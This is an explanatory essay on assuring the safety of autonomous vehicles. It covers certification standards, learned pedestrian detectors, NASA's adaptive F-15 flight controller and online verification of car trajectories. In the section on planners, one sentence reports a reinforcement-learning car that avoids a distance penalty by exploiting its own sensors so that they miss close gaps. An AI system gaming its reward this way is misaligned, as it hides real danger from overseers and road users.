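# Safety assurance of autonomous vehicles that learn, replan and coordinate

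## What has to be assured and why the usual methods fall short

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft or other machine that drives or flies itself for at least part of a journey. Safety assurance means using evidence that others can check to justify confidence that such a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated use. Car and aircraft makers have assured brakes, engine controllers and autopilots for decades. Their procedures depend on engineers being able to specify what each piece of software must do before anyone builds it. Much of the software in an autonomous vehicle does not meet this condition, because some of it learns its behaviour from data and the vehicle replans as it moves, often among other machines that do the same.

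### The driving loop, and a crossing

An autonomous vehicle repeats one cycle many times a second. Perception software turns raw signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software computes a path from that list, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle moves, which changes the scene, and the cycle starts again. In a car, the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions make up the automated driving system (ADS). Those conditions (roads, weather and speeds) are its operational design domain (ODD). A town shuttle's ODD might be six streets, in daylight, below 45 km/h.

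Suppose an automated car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network's numerical settings, called weights, come from training on example images, so the detector is a learned component. If the weights stay fixed while the car is in use, the detector is a frozen model. A planner uses the detector's output to compute whether to brake, wait or steer around what was detected. A second automated car, from another manufacturer, is following with its own detector and planner.

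A car can be unsafe even if each of its parts scores well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points to the boundaries between the parts, where information about uncertainty can get lost or change its meaning. For example, a detector may report "pedestrian" with 60 per cent confidence, but if the planner receives only the word, it treats the detection as certain.

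### How engineers assure conventional software

ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software show the usual method. Their terms differ, but under both, engineers work from what could go wrong down to lines of code, then back up through tests. The crossing example illustrates this if we temporarily replace the network and the planner with a simple hand-written braking program.

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone. They rate each one by its severity, by how often the situation arises and by how well the people involved could avert the harm. Failing to brake for a person on a crossing rates badly on all three, which puts it at level D, the highest of the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which start at A. The level determines how rigorous the later work must be. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted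 75 techniques in the standard's part on software, each recommended more or less strongly depending on the level. Aviation's scale runs in the opposite direction, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to level E for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Each hazard gives rise to a safety goal, in this case that the car must not hit a person on the crossing. Engineers refine the goal into requirements precise enough to test. For example, the system must command full braking within a tenth of a second when the object list contains a person on the crossing and the car is closer than its stopping distance plus five metres. A set of such requirements is a specification. Designers assign the braking requirement to a module, and a programmer writes a line of code with two conditions, one for the person and one for the distance.

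DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements and code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that these links ensure every line of code has a purpose and every requirement is addressed. Verification shows that the code meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification describes what driving on the road requires.

Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measure, structural coverage, exposes code that no requirement accounts for. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and for the braking line a single test does so, with a person present and the car close. Level B adds decision coverage, which calls for another test in which the brakes stay off. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that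 each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for that:

- person present, car close: the car brakes
- person present, car far off: it does not
- nobody present, car close: it does not

Two yes-or-no conditions allow only four cases, so after three tests an engineer knows nearly everything about that line.

### What a learned detector does to this chain

Once the neural network is included again, the first problem is specifying the requirements. Salay and colleagues accept that "identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard, but refining it further is difficult. Drawing on an earlier analysis by Spanfelner and colleagues, they suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". A pedestrian may be a child in a dinosaur costume, or a man hidden from the waist up by the mattress he is carrying. Rules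 capture a human category like this only in part, and the rest has to come from examples.

Developers use a training set in place of a specification, and a training set is always incomplete. Dangerous cases tend to be rare on the road and therefore rare in the data. A good fit to the training set also doesn't verify anything, because the training procedure works by fitting those examples.

Salay and colleagues would accept partial specifications instead. If no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, software can discard any "pedestrian" that is. Salay and Czarnecki developed the idea in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), where they rewrote a clause of ISO 26262 to allow an incomplete specification if developers show "adequate coverage of the input domain". Developers could build the partial specification into training or check the finished model against it. A height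 limit removes some false alarms at the crossing, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a child.

Traceability fails more completely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (August 2024) describes the links between levels of requirements as broken once a system learns its task. The lowest-level requirement is then the trained network, perhaps thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can derive those weights from the requirement above. An engineer can't point to the weights that handle pushchairs in the way they could point to a line of code that compares a distance with a threshold.

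Coverage has the opposite problem, which is that it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so every image runs all of it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 per cent of the code. A detector could therefore achieve full coverage with one photograph of an empty crossing and still miss every person who uses the crossing.

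Testing has to cover the range of possible inputs, and there are far too many to try each one. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 values, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of those images are noise, so testers sort inputs by meaningful attributes such as light, rain, clothing and how much of a person is hidden. Ten attributes with five values each still make almost ten million combinations. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) argue that methods that prove a network stable in a small neighbourhood around a given input face the same difficulty, because nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which it ought to be stable.

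Retraining makes matters worse by undermining evidence that engineers already hold. When a programmer edits the line of braking code, colleagues can work out which modules depend on it and repeat the tests for those modules. They cannot isolate the effects of retraining a network in this way. Many weights contribute to every output and training adjusts them together, so a few hundred new images of cyclists may worsen the network's response to wheelchairs. A loss of correct behaviour caused by an intended improvement is called a regression. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different solution even from the same data, and that two solutions may differ widely in structure while behaving alike. They argue this from how training algorithms work and do not measure how often it happens. Old test results therefore cannot be assumed to hold after retraining, but the argument does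 not establish how much a typical retraining changes.

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that many still apply to neural networks, chiefly those that treat the unit as a black box. Engineers can inject faults into a network by cutting links or changing weights at random, but a rule against reusing variable names has no counterpart there.

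Salay and colleagues hold that the analysis of failures needs no change, because a faulty network fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. The FAA is less confident and warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour. I think the two positions are compatible only up to a point. Designers who know that the detector can miss a person can plan for a miss without knowing when to expect one.

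### Planners and other vehicles

A planner raises a different difficulty, even when people wrote every line of it and each line traces to a requirement. Engineers can usually say what a plan must satisfy, for instance that no path comes within a metre of a person. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) suspect that some vision algorithms are intrinsically unverifiable for the properties that matter to safety, but think engineers could formulate checkable properties for learned planners.

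A planner that recomputes ten times a second produces 36,000 plans an hour, and nobody reviews them before the car follows them. Testers sample situations and hope that the rest resemble the sample. If a delivery van blocks half the crossing, the planner may combine a swerve, a gap in traffic and a late brake in a way that no test covered. The planner also depends on the detector's object list, so a car that keeps a metre from every listed person can still run over someone the detector missed.

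Learned planners add another hazard. In reinforcement learning, developers train software by rewarding good outcomes, and if the reward is badly designed, the software can score well while driving badly. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its own sensors so that they don't register the short distance.

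Two cars can each meet their specification and still collide. Suppose both travel at 12 m/s (43 km/h), with the second seven metres behind the first. The first car's specification allows it to brake at up to 9 m/s² for a person on the crossing. The second car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and its specification requires a gap large enough to avoid a collision if the car ahead also brakes at 6 m/s². The gap it needs is the distance it covers while reacting, plus its own braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car ahead. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration.

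Under the specification's assumption, the required gap is 6 + 12 − 12 = 6 metres, so a gap of seven metres is enough. Then a child steps out and the front car brakes at 9 m/s². The required gap becomes 6 + 12 − 8 = 10 metres, and the rear car hits the front car at about 22 km/h. Neither manufacturer's tests would have found a fault, because the error is in an assumption about the other manufacturer's car.

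Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend starting with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before assigning requirements to each vehicle and component. This approach would catch the braking mismatch, provided someone has the authority to set requirements for both manufacturers.

### What regulators accept so far

The existing aviation rules can accommodate a neural network where they are least demanding. Dmitriev and colleagues worked through DO-178C for a frozen network at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and concluded that developers can meet all the objectives by treating the trained network as a low-level requirement. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links become a problem only at higher levels.

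Collins Aerospace followed much the same route in an early project, building a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots and agreeing with the FAA on how to show compliance at level D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) presents this as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm. Cofer works for Collins. Pilots can also ignore the network's advice, so the project provides little evidence that these processes can certify a detector that triggers the brakes.

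For more demanding uses, authorities are shifting attention from code to data and training. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls this learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs adequately on data it was not trained on. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept no learned items at the two most critical levels. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. The joint aviation industry standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group, lists 31 December 2026 as its target date. Carmakers have had their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), since December 2024. Alongside ISO 26262, it sets out how to derive safety requirements for learned components and argue that they are met.

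### Safety cases

When no fixed list of tests is enough, developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the form that Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues describe, it starts from a claim such as "the car is acceptably safe at this crossing", which is too vague to test. The developers divide it into narrower claims, such as ones about the detector's miss rate in rain or the braking distance on wet asphalt, until evidence can directly support or refute each one. They also explain why the evidence bears on the claim. Test results, proofs and operating experience can all serve as evidence, although Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that miles driven will be enough alone. Learned components need their own argument patterns. A safety case also has to cover the future, and Bloomfield,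 Fletcher and colleagues say it should at minimum address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its environment, the threats to it and its own failures develop.

### Four kinds of change

When people say that an autonomous vehicle "adapts", they can mean four different things. Two change the software, one changes only the software's behaviour, and one changes only whether that behaviour is still right.

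| Kind of change | What changes | Is the software altered? | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The model's parameters, during operation | Yes, on the vehicle itself | The detector's weights shift after each trip |
| Retraining | The model's parameters, away from the vehicle | Yes, through an update | A new detector arrives overnight |
| Replanning | The course of action | No, only the behaviour | The car takes a new path around a van |
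| Change in the surroundings | Roads, weather, road users, other vehicles | No, but its behaviour may change or become unsafe | Electric scooters start using the crossing |

These changes trigger one another. For example, scooters appear, the detector misses some of them, and the developer retrains it. The updated car may now brake at different moments, which changes the surroundings of the car behind it, even though that car's own software has not changed.

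The FAA divides systems by whether they keep learning in operation. Those that don't, which it calls learned AI, are static in use, so engineers can assess a version before release. A replanning system with frozen weights also counts as learned AI, however many new paths it computes. Each retrained version needs its own assurance, which limits how often developers can release updates, and approval authorities must decide how much of the assessment to repeat. If the operating environment changes beyond what the developer originally considered, the FAA would handle this through existing safety monitoring of aircraft in service.

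The FAA uses "learning AI" to mean AI that changes while it operates. No one can assess each version, because the system may change again moments later, in flight and with no engineer present. Assurance therefore has to cover the learning process itself, including the possibility that the system learns something false and gets worse. The FAA considers this a research topic and expects it may require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

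## A NASA flight controller that learned in the air

In early 2006, NASA began flying a system that the FAA would now class as learning AI. Gen 2, the second version of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, changed the weights of small neural networks while a pilot was flying. It was meant to keep an aircraft flyable after damage nobody had planned for. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B fighter with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. It had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and any control surface, so NASA could use software to imitate damage on an undamaged aircraft.

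### The control loop

When the pilot pulls the stick back to raise the nose, a reference model, a short formula for how the F-15 should respond, converts the movement into a desired pitch rate in degrees per second. Dynamic inversion then uses a simplified model of the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate the control surface positions that should produce that rate. The aerodynamic model is never exact, so a feedback stage compares the measured pitch rate with the desired one and corrects the command based on how large the error is and how long it has lasted.

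This part of the controller is fixed, and it copes with moderate differences between the aircraft and the model. Losing the use of a stabilator is a larger change. The F-15 has two of these movable tail surfaces, which provide most of its pitch and roll control. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that when one jams, pulling the stick produces half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. The neural networks add a command meant to cancel the remaining errors.

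The controller had one network each for pitch, roll and yaw (the nose swinging left or right). Each network multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. With seven inputs for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, the system had only 23 weights, and engineers knew the purpose of each. The fourth pitch weight, for example, carried roll signals into pitch control. The tracing problem found in pedestrian detectors therefore hardly arose here. But nobody could know before a flight what values the weights would take.

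### How the weights changed

The software updated the weights up to 80 times a second. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues set out the rule before the flights. For a single weight it is

Ẇ = −G (U_err B_a + L |U_err| W)

- W is the weight, and Ẇ is the rate at which it changes.
- B_a is the input that the weight multiplies.
- U_err is the learning signal, which combines the present tracking error with its accumulated total.
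- G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
- L sets the strength of a damping term that restrains the weight's growth.

The first product, U_err B_a, links errors to the conditions in which they occur. If the nose lags whenever the pilot commands it upwards, the error and the command are both positive, so the weight falls. The controller subtracts the network's output from the commanded acceleration, so a falling weight strengthens the command.

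The damping term pulls the weight back towards zero, and pulls harder as the weight grows. Under a constant error and a constant input, the weight would settle at a size of B_a/L, where the two terms cancel. Both terms contain the error, so the weight stops changing when the error reaches zero.

NASA also kept the networks from reacting to trivial errors. Engineers flew a healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, recorded the errors, and set a threshold at 120 per cent of them. Errors below it fell in a "dead zone" and caused no learning. Each network weight had an upper and a lower limit.

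### The limits around the learner

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, while the surrounding flight control system had four channels. The engineers worried most about a hardover failure, in which a command drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme and keeps it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes two safeguards, both in the flight control computers and not in the computer that ran the networks.

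One safeguard monitored angle of attack, roll rate, acceleration, altitude and other quantities, and returned the aircraft to its conventional controller if any of them left a set range. It reacted too slowly in a simulated pitch-up hardover, where it disengaged the networks at 6 g but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor didn't trip.

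NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which places a moving window around each network command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction reaches its edge. The limiter then slows the command to the window's speed, stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the simulated pitch-up peaked at about 2.3 g. The arrangement is an early example of runtime assurance, and the next section describes a car that applies runtime assurance to its plans.

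To check the structural loads, engineers simulated a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, or 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally flew only the conditions in which loads stayed within 80 per cent of the design limit. For some of the largest failures in these runs, the limiter disengaged the networks almost as soon as they engaged, until the engineers replaced preprogrammed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot's. A limiter strict enough to catch a runaway command can also cut off a large correction that the aircraft needs. NASA compromised by keeping the window tight before a failure, changing it for the three seconds after one, and then changing it again.

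### A jammed stabilator

For the first kind of simulated damage, software held the left stabilator still, either at its normal trimmed position or two or four degrees away from it. Two test pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Without a failure, both rated fine tracking at 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recorded these ratings for the same task with the stabilator jammed:

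| Position of jammed stabilator | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The failure turned out to be milder than NASA had wanted, because the pilots also learned to handle it. Pilot A struggled with it at first but gave much better ratings on a later day without help from the networks, which left little room for improvement.

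Pitch control improved in some flights. For Pilot A, with the surface two degrees from trim, the aircraft responded more quickly and the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands fell by about 30 per cent. But Pilot B twice had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft rocking. The fixed controller had not caused this in the same task.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was the fourth pitch weight, which had grown to 0.33. This reduced the unwanted pitching during roll commands but distorted the roll response. When they set the weight to zero, the roll response looked normal again, but the unwanted pitching returned. Increasing the size of the first roll weight from 0.15 to 0.50 worked better, restoring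 the roll response with no apparent drawback.

The dead zone, a safeguard against learning too much, kept the networks from making that change, which would have helped. Engineers had derived its threshold from a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors were too small to cross it even while the aircraft was rocking.

The two pilots also flew the same software with the same failure but ended up with different controllers, because the weights depended on the errors each pilot's flying produced. Two pilots and a handful of ratings are too few to establish how often this would happen, but the result shows that we can learn little about the controller one pilot will get by testing a learning controller with another.

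Simulations before the flights had produced more favourable results. Burken and colleagues found that the networks improved control after both a jammed stabilator and a canard failure. With the stabilator jammed, the networks cut the vertical disturbance during roll commands by about 40 per cent. Those runs used preset stick movements, so no pilot could react to the aircraft and start an oscillation.

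### The redesign

NASA then built a revised version, Gen 2a. Burken, Hanson and colleagues identify a deeper flaw in Gen 2 in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. Its networks received the output of the feedback stage as an input, and the software computed that output from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so the corresponding weight tended to grow in only one direction, which made the controller react more and more strongly to errors. Commands from the networks also took four or five update cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, to reach the flight computer. A strong reaction that arrives late causes oscillation, which creates more error and makes the weight grow faster.

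Gen 2a replaced that input and gave each axis a single, smaller dead zone. It also slowed learning during large manoeuvres and shrank the weights slightly at every update. With the stabilator jammed at trim, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without learning, 5 with Gen 2 and 3 with Gen 2a. In turns from one bank angle to the other, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees a second without learning to 7 with Gen 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

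Even after the redesign, four yaw weights kept growing throughout one piloted simulator test of Gen 2a with no failure. Larson and colleagues report that the weights stayed small and caused only minor movements when the system disengaged.

### An aircraft made unstable

The second kind of damage was a better test of what Gen 2 could do. The F-15's canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft close to neutral stability. NASA multiplied this movement by a factor, where 1 was normal and negative values moved the canards the wrong way, destabilising the aircraft in pitch.

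Engineers use two margins to measure how close a control loop is to instability. Gain is how strongly the loop responds to an error, and the gain margin is how far the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay under control, so the danger here was a fall in gain. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the gain margins in decibels, and the table shows them as percentages.

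| Canard factor | Tolerable fall in gain, without learning | Tolerable fall in gain, with learning | Phase margin, without learning | Phase margin, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

For the larger failures, learning restored most of the margin the aircraft had lost, which is the strongest evidence in favour of the system. But margins are defined for a controller with fixed settings, and this controller's settings, its weights, were changing. Bosworth calculated the margins as if the weights had stayed at their average over the test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons with the weights at other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable.

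The weights were also still changing. The test manoeuvre was a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth at increasing speed. When the pilot repeated the sweep at a factor of −1.50 without resetting the networks, the weights changed again and one reached its limit. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but the gain had kept rising, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Further increases could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule reduces tracking error but does not measure stability margin, so it would respond only once an oscillation had produced an error.

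A full-speed sweep is not a normal manoeuvre, though Bosworth notes that a sudden evasive turn or a gust might have a similar effect.

### What the stability proof establishes

NASA's engineers did have a mathematical proof behind the method. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy. If the energy of a swinging pendulum can only fall, we know without calculating its exact path that the pendulum can't keep swinging higher.

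A simplified version has one error, e, and one weight. Let w be the gap between the weight's present value and the value that would cancel the damage exactly. If the fixed feedback has strength k and the input is B, the error and the gap change as follows:

ė = −k e + w B

ẇ = −G e B

The second line is NASA's learning rule without damping. Now define V = e²/2 + w²/(2G), which is never negative and grows with either the error or the gap. Its rate of change is

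V̇ = e ė + w ẇ/G = −k e² + e w B − e w B = −k e²

The terms containing w cancel because the learning rule uses the same e and B that drive the error. V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit. However, the weight may not reach its correct value, because nothing in V̇ forces w towards zero.

The cancellation requires the effect of the damage to be some constant multiple of an input that the network receives. The aircraft must also respond to the network's command without delay and with no control surface at the end of its travel. The equations assume that no pilot is moving the stick in response to what the aircraft does. A steady gust of strength d adds a term e × d to V̇. V can then rise while the error is small, so the weight may drift. NASA's damping term counters this drift, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. According to Burken and colleagues,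 the proof for the F-15 method guarantees that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded.

"Bounded" can still mean too large for the pilot or the airframe. The method had this guarantee in both Gen 2 and Gen 2a, but only one of them rocked Pilot B's aircraft. The simplified proof works for any positive learning speed G, because G drops out of the final result. But Nguyen (2018) points out in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that on a real aircraft, fast learning leaves less tolerance for delay.

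A gain margin gives more practical assurance. If an engineer measures that a fixed loop tolerates a 44 per cent fall in gain, it will tolerate that fall whatever the cause, even one the engineer hasn't thought of, until somebody changes the controller or the aircraft. Nguyen, who led an advanced control group at NASA, stresses that standard Lyapunov theory does not measure how near a system is to instability. NASA defined some candidate measures for adaptive controllers in 2009, but in 2018 Nguyen still regarded stability analysis as perhaps one of the biggest barriers to using such controllers.

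### Why certification stops at learning

The FAA's process poses a more basic difficulty. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a report for NASA by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies, surveys intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation and the obstacles to certifying each. It traces the obstacles to one premise of civil certification, that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Gen 2 was meant for situations its designers could not specify, and it arrived at its final settings only in flight.

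Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviewed 25 kinds of guidance in DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aircraft software standard, and judged that adaptive control complicates only six of them. It makes it harder to define requirements and required performance, plan verification and choose test cases, and these difficulties in turn complicate the certification plan and the records of the software's life cycle. Source code and traceability are no harder to handle than usual, which fits a learner with 23 labelled weights.

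Some developers reply that existing methods can satisfy every item in the standard. Jacklin accepts that a developer could write all the documents, but the standard has no measure of whether they are good enough. Without an approved adaptive controller for comparison, the FAA and the developer would have little basis for deciding. Ten years later, Nguyen reported that commercial airspace still had no certified adaptive flight control software.

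Current FAA policy treats AI that keeps learning in operation separately from other machine learning and leaves it to research. A controller like Gen 2, which could produce 4,800 successive sets of weights in a minute, has no single version to assess before release.

EASA's learning-assurance guidance likewise covers models that developers freeze before approval. In November 2025 the agency began turning this guidance into formal requirements with a proposal on AI trustworthiness. It also plans to extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, but that would not by itself allow a controller to keep learning in flight, since developers can train one in a simulator and freeze it before its first flight.

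The working group drafting the joint industry standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) has planned its first edition around models trained offline. None of these documents yet sets out how a controller like Gen 2 could be approved. Car regulators also face the question of how to approve systems that learn in the field, which the UN rules on driverless vehicles address.

### What freezing gives up

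Freezing the controller lets engineers test the exact version that will fly, measure its margins and repeat the tests after a change. A frozen controller can still adapt to a limited extent, as airliners already do with gain scheduling. Designers prepare separate settings for different speeds, altitudes and configurations, which engineers can inspect before take-off, and the flight computer selects among them.

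Jacklin objects that damage comes in too many forms to list. A control surface can jam at any angle, and a wing can lose any part of its area. Designers could add settings for the most likely failures, but an aircraft with some other failure would have to rely on whatever tolerance its fixed controller happened to have.

The F-15 flights support this objection more for some kinds of damage than for others. When the stabilator was jammed, trained pilots adapted well enough without help, and Gen 2 made things worse for one of them. When the aircraft was destabilised, the fixed controller was close to its limit, and learning restored a useful margin. The argument for learning is stronger for an uncrewed aircraft, which has no pilot on board to adapt to a jammed stabilator, but the NASA tests provide no evidence about flight without a pilot.

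If learning is confined to emergencies, something has to decide when an emergency has begun. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an automatic switch to an adaptive controller impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use a manual one. He sees more promise in letting an untrusted adaptive controller fly within an envelope, with a certified controller taking over at the edge. Engineers more or less know how to certify this arrangement for an intact aircraft, but after damage the certified controller may no longer suit the aircraft. Rushby would then remove the envelope limit, which brings back the problem of deciding when to switch. NASA's test pilots did not face this difficulty, since both of the F-15's stabilators still worked.

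## A car that checks each new plan before following it

In Rushby's scheme, a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one, but a damaged aircraft may have no controller that still suits it. An undamaged car, by contrast, can usually brake to a standstill. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built on this in a method called online verification, which they tested with BMW and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. While the car is driving, a checker examines each new plan. The car may follow the plan only if the checker has also found an escape manoeuvre that ends safely whatever other road users do within the law.

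In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety. The car never causes a collision as long as everyone else obeys the law, but it may still be in one if someone doesn't.

Developers cannot test every traffic scene in advance, just as they cannot test every image a detector might receive. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count about 10^82 scenes with ten other road users and five lanes, even when each position, speed or lane width can take only 20 values. A checker in the car has to deal only with the scene the car is currently in.

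Althoff and Dolan had already tried such checks in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). But a checker that only rejects plans can leave a moving car with no plan to follow, so the Munich method always keeps a safe fallback plan ready.

### One planning cycle

The cycle starts when an ordinary planner, either hand-written or learned, proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. The planner usually bases the trajectory on how other road users are most likely to move. For example, it might assume that the car ahead will hold its speed.

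For each road user that the sensors have detected, the checker computes a reachable set, which is every state the road user could be in at a given future time. The calculation uses a simple model in which a vehicle can speed up or brake at any rate up to a limit. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the limit is 5 m/s², it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on after one second, and between 10 and 30 metres after two. To allow for sensor error, the checker starts from a range of positions and speeds. The model also permits some movements that real vehicles can't make, so the computed set is larger than the true one. That can make the car needlessly cautious, but it can't make the checker miss a possible collision.

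These regions would soon fill the road, so the checker removes movements that break traffic law. Pek turned selected articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted, into formulas. Vehicles may not reverse in a lane or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. They may exceed the speed limit only by a set factor, and those behind the car must keep a safe distance. Pedestrians may use a strip along the edge of the road but may cross only at roughly right angles. If someone breaks a rule, the checker stops assuming they obey it.

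Even if other road users obey the law, the area they could reach grows quickly, so a plan several seconds long often crosses it. The checker therefore approves only the beginning of the plan. It finds the last moment when the car could abandon the plan and still be sure of reaching safety, which Pek calls the time-to-react. From that point it computes a fail-safe trajectory, a complete braking or swerving manoeuvre that avoids everywhere another road user could legally be.

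If the checker finds this manoeuvre in time, the car stores it with the approved beginning of the plan and follows that beginning. If the checker finds none or takes too long, the car follows the manoeuvre it stored in the previous cycle. Meanwhile, the planner keeps proposing new plans, and the car returns to normal driving once one passes the check.

### Where a manoeuvre may end

A manoeuvre must avoid collisions while it lasts and leave the car able to avoid them afterwards. In one of Pek's simulations, a car had two 3.5-second plans for overtaking another car. One ended at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s, 2.7 metres further along the road. Neither caused a collision during the manoeuvre, but after the faster one the car could no longer stop without hitting another vehicle.

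A fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in what Pek calls an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Standing still in a permitted place qualifies, and so does following another vehicle at a safe distance. When the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use the same calculation as in the crossing example:

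d = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ

Here v and a are the car's speed and braking limit, v_b and a_b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act.

In the track tests, the car's braking limit was 4 m/s², the delay was 0.3 seconds, and the assumed braking limit for other vehicles was 5 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, the safe distance is 12.5 − 10 + 3 = 5.5 metres. For a stationary obstacle, the middle term is zero and the safe distance is 15.5 metres.

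The car can also swerve if the next lane is free. At the test car's sideways acceleration limit of 8 m/s², moving across a 3.5-metre lane takes about 1.24 seconds, including a steering delay of 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car covers 12.4 metres in that time, about three metres less than it needs to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. With these settings, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at more than about 27 km/h can avoid it by swerving even when it is too late to brake.

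### Safety from one cycle to the next

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 26 metres ahead and no room to swerve. A faulty planner keeps proposing to hold that speed. If each cycle lasts half a second, the car covers 5 metres per cycle, so a plan can pass only when the gap is at least 5 + 15.5 = 20.5 metres.

- First cycle: the gap is 26 metres, so the plan passes and the gap shrinks to 21.
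- Second cycle: 21 metres is still enough, so the plan passes and the gap shrinks to 16.
- Third cycle: 16 metres is too little, so the plan fails. The car follows the braking manoeuvre it stored in the second cycle and stops half a metre short of the vehicle.

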